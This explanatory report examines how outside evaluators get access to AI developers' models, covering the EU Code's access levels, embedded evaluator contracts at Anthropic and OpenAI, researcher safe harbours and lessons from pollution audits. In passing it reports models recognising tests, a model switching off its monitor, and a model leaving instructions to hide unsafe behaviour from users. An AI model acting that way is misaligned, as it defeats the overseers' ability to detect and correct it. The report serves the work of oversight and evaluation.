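Suppose Larch's model recognises four out of five tests and refuses whenever it recognises one. Only about 60 of the 300 clean runs then show how it would treat a customer. Three divided by 60 is 5%, so the clean result is consistent with up to 50,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, even 3 million clean runs can't put a limit on how often it fails in real use.

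An evaluator could correct for this if she knew how often the model recognised a test, but the model doesn't always write it down. Anthropic found signs of recognition in the written reasoning of its model Mythos Preview 0.8% of the time, whereas probes and a related tool for reading activations found unwritten signs 6.5% of the time. Another tool, which produces written explanations of activations, found such signs 16% of the time in cases where the model had never mentioned a test. These tools infer recognition from patterns in the activations and can be wrong. But when Anthropic suppressed these patterns in Mythos Preview and another model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

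Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should be able to read a model's activations whenever they have reason to suspect that it recognises tests, and to use any method the developer has for suppressing that recognition. Apollo tests models commercially and would benefit from deeper access, but its case also rests on work by Anthropic, which found unwritten signs of test recognition in its own model.

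### Harm before the final version exists

Outside evaluators usually test a version close to the one customers will get. By then, the developer may have trained the model for months and used it internally. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Even a perfect evaluation of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the attack, and it might not have revealed the problem, since the finished product has those safeguards on.

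A model can also do harm during training. Developers train agents by letting them run code and use tools, so an agent that finds a gap in the test environment may reach outside systems before anyone has decided whether to release it. The damage it can do depends on its abilities at that moment and on which computers it can reach, and an evaluator can't determine either from the final version.

Checkpoints help with the first of these. Suppose an early checkpoint of Larch's model often lies about having finished its work, while the final version never does. Training may have removed the habit or taught the model to hide it. Apollo Research points out that safety training can suppress a behaviour and leave the internal pattern behind it in place. An evaluator who has only the final version would not know to look for that pattern, but one with white-box access to both versions can look for it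 in each.

The evaluator needs logs to see what the model did with Larch's passwords and source code during training or internal deployment, because checkpoints can't show this. She also needs to choose which logs to read. The Hugging Face investigators saw a fuller set of transcripts only after they pointed out the gaps in OpenAI's selection.

Outsiders may also be working with older models than insiders are. According to *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, the most powerful internal models were not for sale in late June, and almost no outside safety groups had them. The post predicts that the best public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, though this is a guess and the gap could close again as developers release their models. Evaluators already depend on AI to read more transcripts than people can, so if their tools fall behind, they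 will be using weaker models to check the work of stronger ones.

Testing early also carries a risk. Charnock and colleagues note that over several weeks a developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases. Evaluators can reduce this risk by starting on a checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final version.

### What the EU Code means by "appropriate" access

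The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is an attempt to turn such needs into a common standard. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, its chairs, who are independent experts, call it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't spell out what that means in practice.

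It does name three standards that could count as appropriate. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. "The state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "More innovative" methods are more advanced than the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard.

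| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, raw reasoning, a helpful-only version and the option to switch off classifiers | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
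| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | AL1 plus the model's tools and settings, and how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to the classifiers | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

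Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a model much more capable than the last one. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. They treat AL2 as the state of the art because developers have already offered several parts of it. OpenAI, for instance, has let outsiders fine-tune its models and see log-probabilities. They also think developers could clearly provide AL2 today, since it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably reduce any that arise.

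The mapping is their own reading of the Code, based on what developers have made public, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. More fundamentally, the definition of best practice is weak because it depends on what developers already accept, so the standard stays low if every developer gives evaluators little access.

Apollo reads the Code more strictly. It wants the state of the art for deception tests to include access to activations, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. Apollo points out that the Code already expects a developer's own evaluators to have access to activations and gradients where appropriate, and argues that outside evaluators should normally get the same. If EU officials agreed, developers would have to give outside evaluators a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues still regard as experimental.

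A developer may not have to use outside evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for developers that can demonstrate that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

### What evaluators have received

Developers have often given outside evaluators less access than even the lowest level. Evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the Code existed and Sonnet 4.5 afterward. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

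That limit mattered for Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that this might have been because it recognised them as tests. Finding out would have taken an experiment designed for the purpose, which can rarely be done in a week.

Developers have also held back information. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR a formal statement, called an attestation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful because METR could publish it, and OpenAI would have been embarrassed if it had proved false. But METR had to take the company's word for it. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had told outsiders more about its training data than AL1 requires, or given them more than 20 business days. Private arrangements may have been more generous.

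Access can also differ from one model to the next. In the comments on the forum post, one person wrote that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, but that Apollo had no version of Anthropic's model Fable without the filters that restrict AI research. A METR employee wrote that always having to work with such filters would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do that research. Forum comments are weak evidence of what the companies agreed, and the terms may have changed since.

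The commenters also disagreed about whether evaluators should say publicly what access they have. Secrecy makes evaluators a less attractive target for hackers and spares developers a flood of requests from other groups. But one commenter argued that developers can easily turn such requests down, and that evaluators shouldn't keep quiet about a serious restriction for the developers' convenience. The argument for disclosure is more convincing for published test results, because readers can't tell what a clean result means unless they know which version the evaluator tested and which safeguards were on. The METR employee said that METR usually reports this.

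### Why developers hold back

Besides avoiding bad news, developers have reason to be cautious because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and without having paid to train it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its model LLaMA, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues use this case in their Google-funded study of how access can go wrong, for which they consulted 39 experts.

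They rank the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Sending questions is among the least dangerous, but a competitor can still collect a model's answers and train a cheaper copy on them, a method called distillation. Other researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's design.

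Most of Hurel and colleagues' other examples involve employees, criminals or ordinary software suppliers rather than evaluators, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical. The LLaMA case remains the best precedent for what developers fear, but Meta had given out copies of the model, and evaluators rarely need a copy.

A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let evaluators run approved white-box experiments through a controlled connection. It can also invite them into a secure room, where they are escorted and cannot copy files. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work but thought in 2025 that legal and political obstacles ruled it out as a general system, partly because governments would fear espionage by foreign inspectors. But they expected voluntary visits to work, and the Hugging Face investigators later worked at OpenAI under a voluntary arrangement.

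For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell consider secure enclaves the most promising option. These are isolated parts of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. When they wrote, nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Hurel and colleagues still recommend them in 2026, along with background checks on evaluators, recordings of their sessions, and accounts that expire automatically. These measures could have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, though they can't stop every attack by a hostile state.

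Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because people remember what they read. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry a training method from one to another without meaning to. Developers can limit this by showing evaluators only the documents they need, on site, under a confidentiality agreement. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and recommends "only the minimum information necessary". But if the developer alone decides what is necessary, it can also withhold information that would embarrass it.

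Staff time is a more ordinary problem. Someone has to build the secure environment, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and the people who know how may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contract terms and a single staff member to handle all contact, both of which would save time after the first few evaluations. But limited staff time explains short visits better than it explains withholding a model's raw chain of thought, which takes little staff time to share if the developer already records it.

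Many of these concerns point toward staged access, where evaluators start by asking the model questions and get more access only if they find something worrying. This keeps most secrets safe most of the time. But an evaluator limited to the first stage may never see the evidence that would justify more access. Most of the recognition that Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview did not appear in the model's written reasoning, so an evaluator who read only that text would have had little reason to ask for activations. Developers could avoid this problem by basing the starting level of access on the model's abilities, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

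### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer. They can test products that anyone can buy, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face analysis. But customers of AI companies have to accept terms of service, which often forbid what a safety researcher wants to try.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman et al., Stanford HAI, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The terms did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit, and companies had suspended some who reported flaws. A researcher without an account can't check whether the company has fixed the flaw. Some developers may have changed their terms since the review.

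Software security had a similar dispute and now has established practices that AI lacks. Many companies promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith, researchers know how to report what they find, and the US Department of Justice has safeguards for such work. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a similar safe harbour, meaning protection from bans and lawsuits for good-faith research. AI developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Klyman and colleagues found that developers had kept this promise unevenly, with some paying for reports of security flaws but few encouraging safety research.

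A researcher who gets Larch's model to write a break-in plan would report the method to Larch privately, give the company a fixed time to repair the safeguard, and then publish. Larch would agree not to sue her or close her account. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication indefinitely by saying it was still working on the repair.

Developers may worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A safe harbour wouldn't protect anyone who sold a jailbreak or used one to rob someone, but an automated system can't always tell researchers from criminals from the first suspicious request. Larch could let researchers register in advance, or give them a quick way to appeal against a ban. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already take applications from organisations that do security work, according to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*.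 The commenter knew of no similar route past the filters on AI research. Registration also lets the company decide who counts as a researcher, so a right to appeal to someone independent would suit critics better.

Developers can adopt a safe harbour voluntarily, but Klyman and colleagues want policymakers to prioritise it. If a legislature wrote one into law, a researcher could test a product against the company's wishes without fear of a lawsuit. But she could still test only what customers can use. To examine an unreleased model or read its logs, she would need the developer's invitation or help from a regulator that can demand access, such as the EU AI Office.

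## Placing evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 the heads of two developers offered outsiders an invitation of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the pace at which its models improve, and he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. These are outside evaluators who work within the developer, with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI. By the end of November both companies had signed agreements, but OpenAI's gave evaluators noticeably less than Altman had promised.

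### What the developers promised

Evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies because many dangers come from how a company works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that safety depends on whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model, and on how the company responds to worrying behaviour. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, might also tamper with its successor long before any customer uses it.

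Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Regulators place examiners in large banks' offices because a large bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside does. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't remove her, whereas an embedded evaluator is there under a contract that the developer chose to sign.

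The pledges covered publication as well as access. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Neither phrase makes clear what happens when a finding depends on a trade secret.

In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". It is one page long, and its signatories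 left open how the reviews should work.

The accord therefore covered more companies but held them to a lower standard. A developer could plausibly meet it by letting one firm read some documents for a week, which is far short of employee-like access. This mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. As thezvi noticed, the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

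Evaluators published their minimum conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

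Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The account rests on unnamed sources. But one of them also said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October, and a week later the company announced terms that gave it no veto. The public pledges probably helped the evaluators, since a developer that has promised independent scrutiny needs a respected evaluator to accept its terms.

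### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic promised Faculty access "comparable to an employee's" for testing models and their safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work. They were still working out the details when they announced the deal in September.

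The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much more definite. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

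Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the design, but says it will generally try to share design details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. The METR team works apart from the rest of METR. Clubic explains that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

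Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the contract specifies. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing material. METR therefore needed Anthropic's agreement to the contract, but doesn't need it again to publish each unwelcome finding.

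Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, from August. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterward. The company told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve what new evaluators publish while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. That is a fair reason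 to check a new evaluator's facts, but the right of approval also lets Anthropic block a report whose facts are correct.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later, and each of its four evaluators has a different task. METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, query checkpoints, and read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. A second METR assessment would cover the monitors, but OpenAI and METR were still discussing its scope, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

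METR had already done similar work at OpenAI during the summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched. It also reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs and could not disclose redactions independently.

Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. It can see relevant code and training data, query checkpoints, and read the reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs where OpenAI has them. But this access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty,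 though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests would catch a model that deceives people, manipulates them or games its tests for reward. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Goodfire's position is different because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, although it will also publish some of what it learns. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. The work may well make models safer, but a contractor that helps build a model is poorly placed to certify it.

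The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed public terms. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and many transcripts |
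| Who approves the evaluator's staff | – | – | OpenAI |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | People whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | – |
| Payment | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public material |
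| Limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing from staff conversations without an attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |

Transluce refuses payment to protect its independence, though the free computing it receives is also worth money. Its staff were due to start in early December, so their six weeks would run into January 2027. Apollo did not say when its four-month pilot would begin. If it began at the announcement, it would end in mid-March, though Apollo plans two reports and could publish the first one sooner. Until the evaluators finish, the contracts are the best guide to how much they can achieve.

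### Four clauses that decide an evaluator's influence

Apollo's staff may learn a lot from conversations that they can't publish. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend while a new model was writing code. The researcher can look for that weekend's logs to confirm the story herself. If she can't confirm it, she has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

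This rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer could be mistaken. But the logs may fall outside the period that Apollo can examine, and then OpenAI decides whether the public hears about what happened that weekend. Readers might learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim without learning that the claim was about a monitor.

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Customers, journalists and regulators will be able to see when OpenAI refuses a request, which gives the company a reason to agree even if it thinks the request is unnecessary. Publishing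 refusals is less useful against a problem that nobody outside the company suspects, because an evaluator can't request a log she doesn't know exists.

The most restrictive clause in Transluce's agreement lets it publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, although it can study at least one internal-only model. If OpenAI judged a model too dangerous to release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept using it internally, the public would not see Transluce's results. OpenAI has some reason for secrecy, since a detailed report on an unreleased model could help competitors or hackers. A short statement that the tests had missed serious deception would reveal much less, but the clause forbids that too.

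Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, so Transluce doesn't have to convince the executives it criticises. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if talking to executives fails. This route could matter a great deal, but it still depends on persuading insiders. If the committee reads the report and does nothing, the contract doesn't allow Transluce to publish its findings about an internal-only model.

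Who controls redaction is harder to judge. Infobae says OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence becomes public, whereas Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may *request* redactions. An evaluator could presumably refuse a request, but Transluce sends disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, with no outside arbitrator, which suggests that OpenAI usually makes the final decision. Both evaluators can at least tell readers when missing evidence has affected their conclusions.

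A developer that reads a report before publication can also influence it without removing any facts. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Such comments often improve a report, but readers can't see where wording has been softened the way they can see where text has been blacked out.

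### Testing a claim that the developer has made

An evaluator who spends six weeks inside a company could easily get lost in thousands of transcripts. To give the work structure, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state a claim about the safety of its models and the evaluator try to verify or refute it. Apollo says this approach draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries.

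Apollo applies this to scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues:

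1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests give no sign that the model is inclined to it.
3. No model attempted it during internal deployment.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, makes the third claim. It first has to specify which models and what period the claim covers, and what counts as an attempt. The evaluator then decides what evidence would prove Larch wrong, such as a log of an agent switching off its own monitor, and looks for it. One genuine example refutes the claim, but a search that finds none supports it only as far as she was able to look.

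An evaluator's chance of finding subversion depends heavily on her access. Suppose Larch's staff ran 2 million sessions with the model and it attempted subversion in ten of them. An evaluator who checks a random 20,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of finding at least one attempt, assuming she recognises it when she sees it. With 200,000 sessions, her chance rises to about 65%. If all ten attempts happened in a month that Larch left out of the agreement, her chance is zero. She can then honestly verify the claim for the agreed months, and Larch can cite the result in a press release without saying which months she checked.

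The method has advantages for outsiders. A precise claim is harder to revise after the evidence comes in, and a reader can tell whether the evaluator tested it. Apollo Research also argues, in its writing on training-run assessments, that an independent party can review sensitive internal material and report only the conclusion. The developer gains credibility without revealing how it trains models. Evaluators who do this for several companies can build expertise that no single developer has much commercial reason to pay for.

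The weakness is that a developer may choose claims that are easy to defend. Apollo reduced this risk by publishing its four claims six weeks before the OpenAI pilot, and OpenAI accepted versions of all of them. One version is slightly easier to satisfy, because it concerns whether subversive reasoning would be *detectable*, while Apollo originally asked whether it would be *detected*. This could matter because the company's monitors can miss reasoning that would be plain to anyone who read it.

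At least one of the claims is also in serious doubt, so it is worth testing. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo, working with OpenAI, had earlier found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users ask for. An evaluator who asks whether training rewarded subversion could plausibly get an answer OpenAI doesn't like.

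### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics said almost immediately that OpenAI's pilots did not match Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. Former OpenAI safety researchers also objected to the conditions.

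Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, in which the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The article, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, argues more broadly that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate.

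OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators have a procedure for getting official statements about things they hear informally, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims.

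Part of the disagreement comes from the word "employee". A developer's accountant can't read its training code, so access like an employee's could mean very little. METR's October proposal offers a better benchmark, which is that an evaluator should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's pilots come closer to this in some respects than in others. Apollo can see code, checkpoints and reasoning that few outsiders have seen. But an employee studying the same questions could presumably walk over to a colleague's desk or follow up a surprising result in a different model, and Apollo's staff need OpenAI's permission to do either.

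The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce says in its own announcement that it doesn't have employee-like access, and Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a developer can offer something much closer to it. OpenAI's point about missing standards explains why it started with pilots, but not why Altman promised more two months earlier. No voluntary agreement can fully answer Mother Jones' broader objection, which applies to Anthropic too because it also chose its evaluator and decided what to keep off limits.

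Even so, the pledge may have had some effect. It gave critics a public standard to hold OpenAI to, and the company responded by promising to go further. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

### When the developer rejects a finding

Suppose Larch's embedded evaluator finds that a new model switched off its monitor in two of 500 trials. Larch's engineers reply that the trials were artificial, and the chief executive decides to release the model anyway.

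The engineers may have a point. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. A developer that gave in to every alarming result would sometimes delay a safe model. But Larch loses money if it accepts the finding, so its judgement of the trials is not enough. The evaluator could ask to repeat the trials with realistic tasks, which would help settle the question if Larch gave her the time and computing power.

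If Larch refuses, her options depend on her contract. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, she could publish the finding and Larch's objection to it, subject to narrow redactions. Under Apollo's terms, she could publish her conclusion, perhaps without some of the evidence. Under Transluce's terms, she could give everything to the board's committee, but could not tell the public while the model remained internal. None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a release. She also needs to publish quickly, because a report published after the release can't affect the decision. In its October proposal, METR asks developers to allow timely publication.

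METR has already disagreed with a developer in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR examined the argument using non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

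Anthropic responded to the criticism. METR published its original review along with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In May METR (2026) said it would update the review again if the final changes materially affected its opinion. An outside evaluator had therefore published an unwelcome judgement and could expect the developer to respond. But the response was a revised document, which is among the easiest changes a developer can make. METR had criticised the argument for low risk but had not shown that the risk was high, so Anthropic could answer with a better argument without changing the model.

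An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research examined a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to provide any formal assessment (*Scheming research*). Anthropic still released the model. A refusal at least stops a developer from presenting the evaluator's visit as approval, and it works best when customers or regulators expect a verdict and notice that it is missing. An embedded evaluator could even leave, but she would lose her access, and the developer could replace her with someone less demanding.

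Outsiders also need to know what a developer does with an evaluator's findings. Apollo warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its safety tests in deciding whether a model is ready for release. If OpenAI shares the records, Transluce could check whether bad results have ever delayed a release, and who approved any releases that went ahead despite them.

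## Keeping the evaluator independent of the company

An evaluator who finds that a developer released a model despite bad results has to decide how plainly to report it. The developer may have chosen her and may be paying her, and it will probably decide whether she evaluates its models again.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a favourable verdict without bribing anyone. Suppose ten honest evaluators would read the same borderline evidence about a model from Larch, the invented developer, and five of them would call the model safe. Larch can study their earlier reports and hire one of those five, who will then call the model safe because she believes it is.

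Once the evaluator has the job, Larch decides whether to renew her contract, which logs to show her next time and whether to offer positions to her best researchers. She knows she could lose all of this if she writes a harsh report, even if Larch never says so. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

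They also cite evidence from credit ratings, where the company that borrows money often pays the agency that rates it. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

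The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

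With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
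- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the old system reported mostly false readings. The law limited fine particles from boilers to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants in the old system met this limit, but when the colleges measured a sample of these plants, 59% of the readings exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

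The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the reform. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time passed far fewer readings at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Readings still clustered just under the limit, though much less than before, which shows that some auditors still cheated.

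About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre in biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution. Those plants averaged about 190, and the legal limit was 30.

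Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. The estimate falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme 1% of readings, but they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' long records of violations.

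The dirtiest plants responded most because an honest audit exposed them to a much greater risk of penalties than it did slightly dirty plants. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. When they found pollution below one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

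The experiment changed what the plants did without persuading their managers that pollution was wrong or that the reform was fair. But it needed the cooperation of the regulator, which, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, approved the changes under study and took part in the research team. Outsiders could bypass the companies because they had persuaded the regulator, which had power over the plants.

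Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. Two years may be too short to reveal every weakness, though, since the colleges that checked the auditors could eventually start colluding with them.

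### Which parts would work for AI

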